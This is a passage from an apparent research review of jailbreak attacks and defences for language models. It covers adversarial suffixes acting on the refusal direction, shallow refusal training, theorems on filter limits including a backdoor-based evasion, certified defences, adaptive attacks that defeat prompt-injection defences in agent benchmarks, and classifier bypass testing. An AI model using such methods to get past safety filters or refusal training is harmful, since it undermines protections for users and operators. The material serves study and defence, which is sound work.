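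They also found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen better than suffixes made on Qwen transferred to Llama 3.2. One possible explanation is that a suffix has to be stronger to work on Llama 3.2, the better-defended model. However, Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to attack with its own suffixes, and Llama 3.2 was the hardest, so the difference may instead come from how easy each target is to attack. Push predicted success for transfers from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but too few transfers from Qwen to Llama 3.2 succeeded to estimate its effect there.

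*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* connects the attention results with the refusal direction. An attention sink is a token, often punctuation or part of the chat template, that receives far more attention from later tokens than others do. Tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks. Increasing their influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and reducing it lowered success by up to 84%. The study attributes this effect to changes along the refusal direction that accumulate from layer to layer and weaken the refusal signal. Both percentages are best cases and are relative to the original success rate, but they are better causal evidence than the regressions because they come from interventions.

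### Searching for a chosen activation

IRIS penalises the refusal direction but keeps a target text. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* searched on the refusal direction alone, testing several objectives on Llama-2-7B-Chat. One objective reduced the refusal signal at a single layer and token, and another at all layers and tokens. Each search ran for 200 steps and produced one universal suffix, which the researchers tested on new requests.

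| | Phrase matching | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal signal reduced at one layer and token | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Refusal signal reduced everywhere | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Refusal direction erased, no suffix | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The paper concludes from the phrase-matching scores that reducing the signal everywhere works best, and that refusal may therefore be spread across the model. But the ranking of the two objectives is reversed under the HarmBench classifier, and both success rates are very low, so the result gives little evidence about where refusal is located in the model.

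The suffixes fell far short of erasing the direction inside the model. A suffix can only produce activations that a string of about 20 tokens can cause, so it gives an attacker much less precise control than editing the activations directly.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* measured this gap for a harmless behaviour as well as for refusal. It built a vector that makes a model answer in German and added it to the activations at the template tokens. It then used a version of GCG to find a suffix that produced nearly the same activations, by minimising the squared difference between the two sets of activations at four layers.

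On Gemma-2-2B, the vector produced German answers to 90% of 30 English prompts, and the suffixes did so for 87%. Ordinary GCG, aiming for a fixed German opening, reached 37%. In the reverse test, adding twice the average change that the suffixes made to the activations, without any suffix, produced German answers to 80% of the prompts. For this behaviour, most of a suffix's effect can therefore be reduced to one vector at the template tokens.

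The effect of the refusal vector was harder to reproduce with a suffix. Subtracting the vector led Gemma-2-2B to give harmful answers to 50% of 22 requests, while the matching suffixes worked on 27% and ordinary GCG on 14%. On Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary GCG did slightly better than the new method. The gaps between the two methods amount to two or three requests, so neither is clearly stronger. In the universal searches that also rewrote the suffix partway through, the activations got about as close to their target for refusal as for German, so a close match does not guarantee a jailbreak.

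The German suffixes also suggest why some suffixes transfer between models better than others. One universal suffix from Gemma-2-2B worked on 73% of new prompts on that model but only 5% on Gemma-2-9B. In another run, GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix as readable text halfway through the search, and the finished suffix worked on 97% of new prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 100% on Gemma-2-9B. Both models probably process a readable instruction in much the same way, whereas the effect of a meaningless string depends on details of the model it was made for. Rewriting did not produce a similar improvement for refusal.

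### Refusal in the first few words

A suffix may need to change only the start of an answer, because refusal training seems to act mostly there. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also tested the version without refusal training, which gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. This version had evidently learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually follows those words.

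Refusal training can succeed by making the first few words of a refusal more likely. In the extreme case, the trained model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero but would still complete the answer if that token appeared. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that models with and without refusal training assign to each token of harmful answers, and found that the probabilities differed mainly at the first few tokens.

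They give two reasons for this pattern. First, people who write training examples rarely begin a harmful answer and then refuse to continue. Second, in reinforcement learning, the developer scores answers the model writes itself, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning for the developer to penalise.

This explains why GCG's strategy of targeting a compliant opening is so effective. If the suffix changes the activations at the template tokens enough to prevent the usual refusal, the model may be unlikely to refuse later in its answer. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer for Llama-2-7B-Chat, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

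To test the explanation, the researchers trained the model further on 256 examples of answers that refuse harmful requests, often after a harmful opening. The attack success rate when an answer began with 40 harmful tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench and from 36.5% to 18.4% on the researchers' own 330 instructions. The model's score on ordinary tasks dropped only slightly.

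Training that reaches deeper into the answer thus helps against suffixes, but less than it helps against a prewritten opening. This may be because a suffix stays in the prompt, where the model can still attend to it while writing later words of the reply. About half of the extra training consisted of ordinary refusals that began with the first word, so part of the improvement may have come from more safety training in general.

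*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) got a similar effect by changing the order of the training examples. Its method made the tokens of unsafe answers less likely throughout the response. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, it suppressed them on average 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference optimisation did. The trained models were also harder to attack with prewritten openings.

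Shallow refusal training is a risk for organisations that fine-tune a model for their own work. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Limiting how much fine-tuning could change the first few tokens of its answers kept the rate at 3.2%, with almost no loss in summary quality. The rate barely changed for a Gemma model fine-tuned on the same task, so the size of the increase depends on the model.

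### From small models to deployed systems

Most of the detailed evidence comes from small models. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested their improved search on models with 2 and 8 billion weights, and Ball and colleagues studied no model with more than 13 billion. Evidence for the refusal direction itself extends to models with 72 billion weights, but it does not show that suffixes act on that direction in the same way in larger models.

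*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* also tested a search through mixtures of tokens on several sizes of Gemma 3. The success rate, measured by phrase matching, was 58% on the 1B model, 34% on the 4B model and zero on the 12B model. The paper suggests that larger models may spread refusal over more directions, but it did not measure this, and its searches used limited compute.

In models that reason before answering, many tokens separate the template from the final answer. A suffix that changes the first word may therefore have less influence on a decision the model reaches several hundred words later.

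The refusal results also do not cover every attack on a high-risk system, because a suffix that changes how a model scores a loan application or sorts a medical note may not have to overcome a refusal. The German experiments suggest that such a suffix could still act through the template tokens, but deeper refusal training would do little to stop it.

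## What can be proved about suffixes and defences

An experiment can show that a particular suffix works, but a failed search cannot show that no suffix exists. A proof can settle whether one exists if the model, the attacker and the defence fit its assumptions.

### Rare behaviour and the prompts that bring it out

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back. They write the probability that a model gives to a text as a mixture:

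P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model has read anything. A prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the bad component become

α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

Text that the bad component is much more likely to produce therefore pushes the model towards that component. Suppose the English-only model contains a French-producing component with a weight of one in a million, and each French sentence is 22,000 times more likely under that component than under the other component. One French sentence in the prompt raises the odds on French from about 0.000001 to 1 to about 0.022 to 1, and a second raises them to about 484 to 1.

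In the theorem, β is a lower limit on how much each sentence adds, on average, to the logarithm of that ratio (about 10 in the French example). Wolf and colleagues score the model's next sentence from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. They prove that some prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the model's average score to within ε of the bad component's level, or lower. With β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 1.8 sentences when α is one in a million and 3.1 when it is one in a trillion. Making the behaviour a million times rarer costs the attacker less than a sentence and a half.

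For Llama models, log 1/α is estimated to lie between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20, so an attack of between one and seven sentences is guaranteed to succeed. Having the model write 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only (log 1,000)/β to that length, or 0.7 of a sentence at β = 10. A protective system prompt helps more because, under some further assumptions, the length that guarantees success grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt.

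### How realistic the mixture is

A model can always be split into two components, for example by dividing its training texts into two groups. The demanding assumptions are that the bad component stays bad after every prompt and that it stays distinguishable from the good one by at least β per sentence, however long the text gets. If the difference fades as the text grows, the simple formula no longer holds.

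Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-13B-Chat to be disagreeable and fed its sentences to the original. The original became disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the length they had calculated from their fitted α and β. The default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. These estimates are rough because they used the unmodified chat model as P₊ when measuring β and as the whole mixture in this test, and it cannot be exactly both.

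Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* by filling prompts with more and more examples of a behaviour. On Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning lowered the starting weight of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back, as the mixture predicts. However, formulas that assume no mixture fitted the real models about equally well, and the researchers do not claim to have proved that language models work as mixtures. In small models trained on artificial data, preference optimisation changed the components as well as their weights, so a theorem about fixed components may describe such training poorly.

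Even if the mixture is accurate, the theorem does not show that gradient search will succeed. Its proof builds the prompt from several sentences sampled from the bad component. An attacker does not have that component, but a fine-tuned copy of the model may be an adequate substitute. GCG looks for about 20 tokens that make a chosen opening likely. The theorem does not show that such a short string exists, that gradient search would find it, or that it would work on another model. It does, however, refute an operator who argues that a behaviour is out of reach because training has made it extremely rare.

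*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves a newer theorem about training. It treats inputs as points in a continuous space and assumes that the relevant functions are analytic, so their values in any small region determine their values everywhere in a connected space. Suppose a model must match one function exactly on a region of harmful inputs and another on a region of benign inputs. Matching the first function on the harmful region forces the model to match it on the benign region too, so it can do both only if the two functions are the same.

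The theorem depends on the requirements being met exactly. The function 1/(1 + e^(−100x)) is analytic, yet it is within 10⁻⁴³ of 0 for every x below −1 and within 10⁻⁴³ of 1 for every x above 1. A model could in principle come equally close to meeting two different requirements, so the theorem does not show that safety and usefulness must conflict in practice.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

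Many operators place a small model in front of the main one to reject harmful prompts. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no such filter can work if it is much faster than the main model and must let ordinary prompts through.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The creator multiplies two secret primes to get n, picks a number r and asks for the result of starting from r and squaring t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n. With primes 5 and 11, n is 55. If r is 2 and t is 100, the puzzle is to find the remainder of 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰, and a solver who does not know the primes has to square 100 times. The creator can replace the exponent 2¹⁰⁰ with its remainder after division by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, which is 16. Computing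 2¹⁶ takes only four squarings, and its remainder after division by 55 is the answer, 31. Anyone can factor 55, so real puzzles use enormous primes.

Software that writes text uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens. In the proof, the attacker replaces those numbers with a puzzle and an encrypted request that only the puzzle's solution unlocks, which produces an innocent-looking prompt. The model in the proof recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. A filter that could tell these prompts from ordinary ones could also tell the puzzle from random noise without solving it, which would contradict the assumption that the puzzle is secure. Cryptographers have relied on that assumption for decades, but nobody has proved it. A large enough quantum computer would break this particular puzzle.

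The theorem rules out only filters that are very much faster than the model. If the model can take about t steps, the proof covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε, where ε is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. If t is a trillion and ε is 0.5, for example, the filter would have to take far fewer than a million steps. In their revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball, Gluch and colleagues point out that a common filter, Llama Guard 4, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models. But a filter a tenth or a hundredth of the model's size is still too powerful for the theorem to rule out.

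The model in the proof is also artificial, since its designers built it to look for puzzles. Ball, Gluch and colleagues conceded in 2025 that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that an outside body imposing a filter would need it to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a fair reply to anyone who promises a universal filter, but it does not show that a particular hospital's filter will fail on that hospital's model. The proof also does not concern GCG suffixes, which usually look nothing like ordinary prompts. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the theorem. The article does report a similar practical attack, in which researchers got past the filters of several commercial chatbots with a simple cipher that the main model could decode.

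A filter as strong as the model could solve the puzzle, so the theorem does not apply to it. Such a filter would roughly double the computation, and Ball, Gluch and colleagues raise the problem that the filter itself would then have to be made safe. They also prove a result that covers stronger filters. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, no filter that runs in polynomial time can recognise the attacker's prompts, assuming that standard encryption is secure. The model has to cooperate with the attacker, perhaps through a backdoor planted during training, and a user who has only a suffix cannot arrange that.

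The revised version concludes that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. The theorem supports only part of this. It shows that a guarantee covering every possible model needs a filter with computing power closer to the model's, or one that can inspect the model's weights, but not that such a filter would be enough.

Filters on the model's answers face a different limit. Ball, Gluch and colleagues construct a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The harm shows only after a very long computation, which represents consequences in the world. Their practical example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. A lender could face this problem, because the harm might appear only after years of decisions. The theorem does not rule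 out filtering where harm is easy to recognise, as when a prescribing system recommends ten times the maximum dose.

### Erasing tokens and checking again

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proved a positive result for a defence called erase-and-check. The defence runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. For d = 20, this takes 21 filter calls.

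Suppose an attacker adds a 14-token suffix to a harmful request. The version with 14 tokens removed is the original request, so if the filter recognises that request, the defence must reject the prompt. This holds for every suffix of up to 20 tokens, whoever wrote it and however much they knew about the defence. The share of attacked requests that erase-and-check catches is therefore at least the share of clean ones that the filter catches:

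detection rate with suffix ≥ filter's detection rate without suffix

A Llama 2 filter caught 92% of 520 AdvBench requests, and a small DistilBERT-based classifier trained for the task caught all 120 in its test set. Those detection rates are also the guaranteed rates. On its own, the small classifier missed every request when a 12-token GCG suffix was added. The guarantees still depend on the choice of requests. With 120 successes in 120 tests, sampling error alone allows a true rate as low as about 97%, and the classifier's training requests came from the same repetitive list as its test requests.

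The defence also rejects some harmless prompts, because a prompt has to pass all 21 checks and removing words can change its apparent meaning. "Which drugs kill streptococcus?", for example, becomes "Which drugs kill". Kumar and colleagues, who had trained the small classifier on shortened harmless prompts, measured false alarm rates of about 2% to 3%. The rate would be 19% if each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and the errors were independent, but the versions overlap, so their errors do too. At the measured rates, a hospital system that handles 10,000 questions a day would reject 200 to 300 of them, assuming its questions are no harder than the ones ChatGPT wrote for this test.

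The guarantee does not cover attempts to make harmless text look harmful. Kumar and colleagues reason that no user would want their own prompt rejected, but someone who can plant text in a shared document might want a rejection, for instance to stop a system from processing a rival's application.

Defending against text inserted in the middle takes many more checks, because the defence does not know where to cut. It has to try every starting point and every length:

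| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Versions to check for a 100-token prompt |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block, anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Scattered, anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

Each extra version of a prompt that the filter checks adds another chance of a false alarm. With the Llama 2 filter, accuracy on harmless prompts fell faster when the defence covered blocks inserted anywhere than when it covered only suffixes, and the researchers stopped at 12 erased tokens. For scattered tokens, even the small classifier took 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover two tokens and 28 seconds to cover six.

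The guarantee does not cover longer suffixes or attacks that reword the request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that inspect or alter the prompt, identifies the central condition as the adversarial text being in one stretch of limited length at the end. Erase-and-check also works only when the prompt contains a harmful request. The suffixes that Liu and colleagues used against Jev changed correct decisions about harmless documents, so removing them would leave nothing for a safety filter to flag.

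### Certificates from random changes

Other certificates rely on voting. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its original certificate, which appears in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, assumes that a suffix always stops working once k of its characters have changed. If each copy has an 80% chance of having at least k suffix characters changed, then with 11 copies the defence blocks the attack at least 98.8% of the time.

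Real suffixes can survive k or more changes, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) allows for this with a probability of up to ε. If ε is 0.1 in the same example, the share of copies that resist falls from 80% to 72%, and the guarantee falls from 98.8% to 94.2%. Unlike the guarantee for erase-and-check, both versions depend on how fragile the attacker's suffix is. An operator can measure that only on known suffixes, and an attacker can search for sturdier ones.

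*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) avoids assumptions about fragility by showing a classifier only k randomly chosen units out of N, many times over, and taking the most common answer. If an attacker has changed r units, the chance that a sample contains none of them is

ρ = C(N − r, k)/C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. At worst, the attacker controls every other sample. He can then take a share of 1 − ρ from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, so the lead has to exceed 2 − 2ρ. The paper prints the threshold as 1 − 2ρ, which cannot be right, because it would certify a near-tie whenever ρ is above one half.

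This method could in principle protect any decision between fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan. Suppose an application has 50 units and the classifier sees 10 at a time. If an attacker changes two units, the leading answer needs a margin of 73 percentage points to be certified. If the attacker changes five, the required margin exceeds 100 points, so no certificate is possible. Showing the classifier only five units at a time lowers the required margin for five changes to 85 points, but the classifier must then reach the same answer from almost any five units of the application.

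Suffixes are especially difficult for methods that hide tokens at random. If each token is hidden with probability b, all d tokens of a suffix disappear with probability b^d. For d = 20, that is 12% when b is 0.9 and about one in a million when b is 0.5. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) shows that the guaranteed score under attack cannot exceed b^d. Its method instead replaces tokens with random ones, so clean and attacked inputs can become the same text, which gives stronger guarantees.

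All these voting methods estimate probabilities from a limited number of copies. *Breaking the Assumptions* calculates that, at the usual 95% confidence level, five copies cannot certify a majority even if they all agree, and six can do so only if the vote is unanimous.

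## Tests of defences against attackers who adapt

Some defences, such as erase-and-check, come with a proof, but most come only with test results. How much those results mean depends on whether the attacker knew about the defence.

GCG selects a suffix because it works on one particular system. If the operator then retrains the model, rewords the system prompt or adds a filter, the old suffix will often fail. That failure reveals little about how hard it would be to find a new suffix that works, so testing with old suffixes can make almost any change look like a defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

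### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The researchers used four kinds of attack: GCG, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, an evolutionary search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts, and a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, they chose the methods they expected to work best, and they checked the successes by hand.

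The table shows some of their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which software agents do office tasks while reading text that an attacker may have planted. The old attack is a fixed text that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | How it works | Ordinary tasks completed | Old attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 75% | 28% | 99% |
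| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Small filter trained on known attacks | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | Small filter trained on known attacks | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 58% | 0% | 89% |
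| PIGuard | Small filter trained on known attacks | 39% | 0% | 71% |

MELON and PIGuard both looked perfect against the old attack. PIGuard held up best against attackers who adapt, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

The old test is even more misleading on GPT-5 Mini. With no defence, the old attack never succeeded on this model, while the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. Anyone who added a worthless defence and replayed the old attack would therefore have measured perfect protection. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack with the adaptive search than other models were, and the success rate ranged from 47% to 81% depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget to raise those rates.

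On Llama-3.3-70B, the search beat the MELON defence 76% of the time when the attacking model was given no information about MELON, and 95% of the time when it was given full details of MELON's design and code.

Nasr and colleagues tested gradient search against only one defence, RPO, so their paper contains little evidence about it. RPO also uses gradients, to find protective text that the operator adds to the prompt. The gradient attack, GCG, succeeded against RPO 96% of the time, and reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time. The researchers still call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

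Human testers did better than the automated search. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search, limited to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 69%. This compares many people with a single run of a program. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, but the search outperformed the other two.

The researchers didn't test defences that make an agent settle its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack would be bound to fail in most of the scenarios. The results therefore don't show that every defence fails. These untested defences suit fewer tasks, since an agent often needs to read something before it can decide what to do.

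### Perplexity filters

GCG suffixes usually look like gibberish, so a filter can search for text that a language model finds improbable. The standard measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x₁ … x_{i−1}))

Here n is the number of tokens. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each had a probability of 1/4. The filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

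A suffix can pass this perplexity test if it is part of a long message. Suppose 180 ordinary tokens have a probability of 1/20 each and 20 suffix tokens have a probability of 1/10,000 each. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 37. Many filters therefore also check short windows of text, and a window that covers only the suffix has a perplexity of 10,000.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) found that both versions of the filter caught essentially every GCG suffix on five open models. The filters also rejected 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions, which the researchers considered too many for a filter used alone.

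Jain and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack by adding a penalty for high perplexity to GCG's loss. A penalty strong enough to get nearly all suffixes past the simple filter got only about 20% past the windowed one, and at that strength the suffixes had almost stopped working as jailbreaks. They attributed this to the weakness of search methods for text, and left open whether better methods would change the result.

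Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, adapted the attack more successfully by dropping the penalty and letting GCG consider only swaps that pass the filter. Their filter scores each pair of neighbouring tokens by how common it is in a trillion tokens of text, with a threshold that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. It stopped nearly all unadapted GCG suffixes. Adapted GCG succeeded on 24% of requests on average across ten models, compared with 28% without a filter. The success rate of a random search that uses no gradients fell only from 89% to 82%.

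Using a language model's probabilities instead of pair counts did not make the filter more effective. On Llama-2-7B, the random search succeeded on 62% of requests against either filter, down from 90% without one. However, beating the language-model filter took about 4.5 times as much computation, so testers with limited computation could wrongly conclude that it is more robust.

A stricter threshold gives more protection. When Boreiko and colleagues set the filter to pass only 95% of ordinary text, the random search succeeded at most about 25% of the time on Llama-2-7B. An operator using this setting would turn away one ordinary prompt in 20.

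Even at the lenient threshold, the filter rejected 0.3% of a set of requests in English, but 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish, because its counts came from mostly English text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, and reports that a perplexity filter did poorly against attacks written in readable language. A hospital would have to test such a filter on its own notes, where abbreviations and dosages may look as improbable as an adversarial suffix.

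### Random changes to the prompt

GCG suffixes are also fragile. *SmoothLLM* (2023) reports that inserting random characters equal to 10% of a suffix's length, or overwriting a stretch of that size, cut GCG's success rate below 1%. The SmoothLLM defence builds on this finding by taking a vote over randomly altered copies of the prompt.

Processing ten altered copies of a request takes about ten times the computing. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) found that changing characters can also leave a model unable to understand ordinary requests, and gives only moderate protection against readable jailbreaks. The paper instead proposes changes that preserve the meaning.

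The suffixes in the original fragility test came from a search that was not designed to make them robust. According to the survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), SmoothLLM also showed some resistance to two adaptive attacks, but its own creators designed both. Nasr and colleagues did not include SmoothLLM among the 12 defences they tested, so its resistance to an independent attacker is less certain than its first results suggest.

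### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, a developer exposes the model to attacks during training and teaches it to respond correctly. The ideal version is a contest between two searches:

minimise over the model: the average, over inputs x, of the highest loss that any permitted change to x can cause

In adversarial training, an inner search looks for the worst attack on the current model, and an outer search adjusts the model to withstand it. For images, one to five gradient calculations can be enough for the inner search. Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images, so running a full search for every training example is impractical. Developers therefore often train on attacks prepared in advance.

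Nasr and colleagues tested three defences of this kind. Two of them, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, train a model to ignore instructions in text marked as data. Against StruQ, an attack using reinforcement learning produced the attacker's chosen output in every case tested. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta-SecAlign, while the evolutionary search reached 96%.

The third defence, circuit breakers, trains the model to shift the activations that accompany harmful output away from their normal values, so that a harmful answer should break down even if the model begins one. In principle, this should work whatever the prompt looks like, but an attack using reinforcement learning still had a 100% success rate on HarmBench requests.

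None of these three tests used gradient search, so they do not show how well a GCG suffix would work. In all three, though, training on a fixed collection of attacks failed to protect against new ones. Nasr and colleagues point out that image researchers found the same thing. Only training that searched for fresh attacks as the model changed gave their models meaningful robustness, and only against the types of attack used in training.

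### Classifiers around the model

The small filters in the table read text before it reaches the model, but a filter can also read the model's answer. A successful jailbreak produces a harmful answer whether the suffix looks strange or natural. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) applied Llama Guard 3 to answers from 13 models and found that GCG's success rate dropped from 64.7% to 8.5%. The filter blocked about the same share of answers for three kinds of suffix. None of the suffixes was optimised to get past the filter, though, so the 8.5% may understate what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

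Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers against people who were trying to beat them. These filters are meant to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses it to write training examples for the classifiers, including translated and disguised ones. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

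Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on the vast majority of questions in a domain, and offered rewards of up to $15,000. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

That prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic and increased compute use by 23.7%. In an automated test, the protected model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. But the 3,000 hours of human testing were on the prototype, so they don't show how robust the later version was.

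Further testing of a system with separate classifiers for prompts and answers found 13 high-risk bypasses in 695,000 queries (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). A bypass counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Successful attacks disguised harmful content so that it looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the prompt or only the answer. The disguise could also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%.

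The newer system reads the request and answer together. To save computing, it starts with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations that the main model has already computed:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are learned numbers, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe takes almost no computing to run. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, it passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system needed 3.5% of the additional computing that the two separate classifiers had required.

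Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the older design flagged only 0.073% in their own measurements, so most of the fall in refusals probably did not come from the new design.

Human testers spent about 1,736 hours on the new system and found one high-risk bypass in roughly 198,000 attempts. No attack got answers to all eight questions at half the normal detail. At the older system's rate, the testers would have found 3.7 such bypasses on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The result therefore suggests an improvement but does not establish its size.

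Results also depend on who does the testing. Participants in the bounty programme found no jailbreak that got an intermediate version of the system to answer all the questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Like the safety filters in erase-and-check, these classifiers would miss a suffix that only changes a loan decision. A lender would need a different safeguard, such as a second assessment that does not use the applicant's free text.

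### Longer reasoning

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to mislead. They changed only how much computing the models used for reasoning and did not train them against the attacks.

In some tests, the attacker tried to make the model answer arithmetic problems wrongly, for example by giving 42 whatever the question. For any fixed amount of effort by the attacker, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Instructions planted in a web page also stopped working in most settings once the model reasoned for long enough. Unlike many defences, longer reasoning usually improves ordinary performance too, although it makes every answer slower and more expensive.

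Harmful requests were harder to defend against. An attacking program could usually reword a request until it was no longer clear that answering would break the rules, and more reasoning by the defending model helped little. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules, which a model cannot reliably enforce when people interpret them differently.

The researchers' closest test to a suffix attack used soft tokens, which are embeddings that gradient descent can adjust without having to match any real token. With no limit on the size of the embeddings, a few soft tokens succeeded almost every time. When the researchers limited them to the size of ordinary embeddings, longer reasoning helped the model resist, but enough soft tokens could still defeat it at the levels of reasoning they tested. Ordinary users cannot send soft tokens, so this attack is stronger than any suffix attack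 they could make.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. The highest level thus roughly doubled the number of attempts needed but did not stop the attacks. The researchers also found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and easier to attack. Operators can watch for this kind of attack by checking for unusually short reasoning.

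Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but only if the reasoning stays hidden. When attackers could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This is a problem for public bodies and lenders, which may want to show the reasoning so that people can challenge a decision.

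Longer reasoning may also help most when a model is already fairly robust, as *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes. This could help explain why longer reasoning protected Qwen3-8B so little in Xu and colleagues' tests. An operator with a fragile model would probably need to train it to be more robust before longer reasoning would help much.

### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

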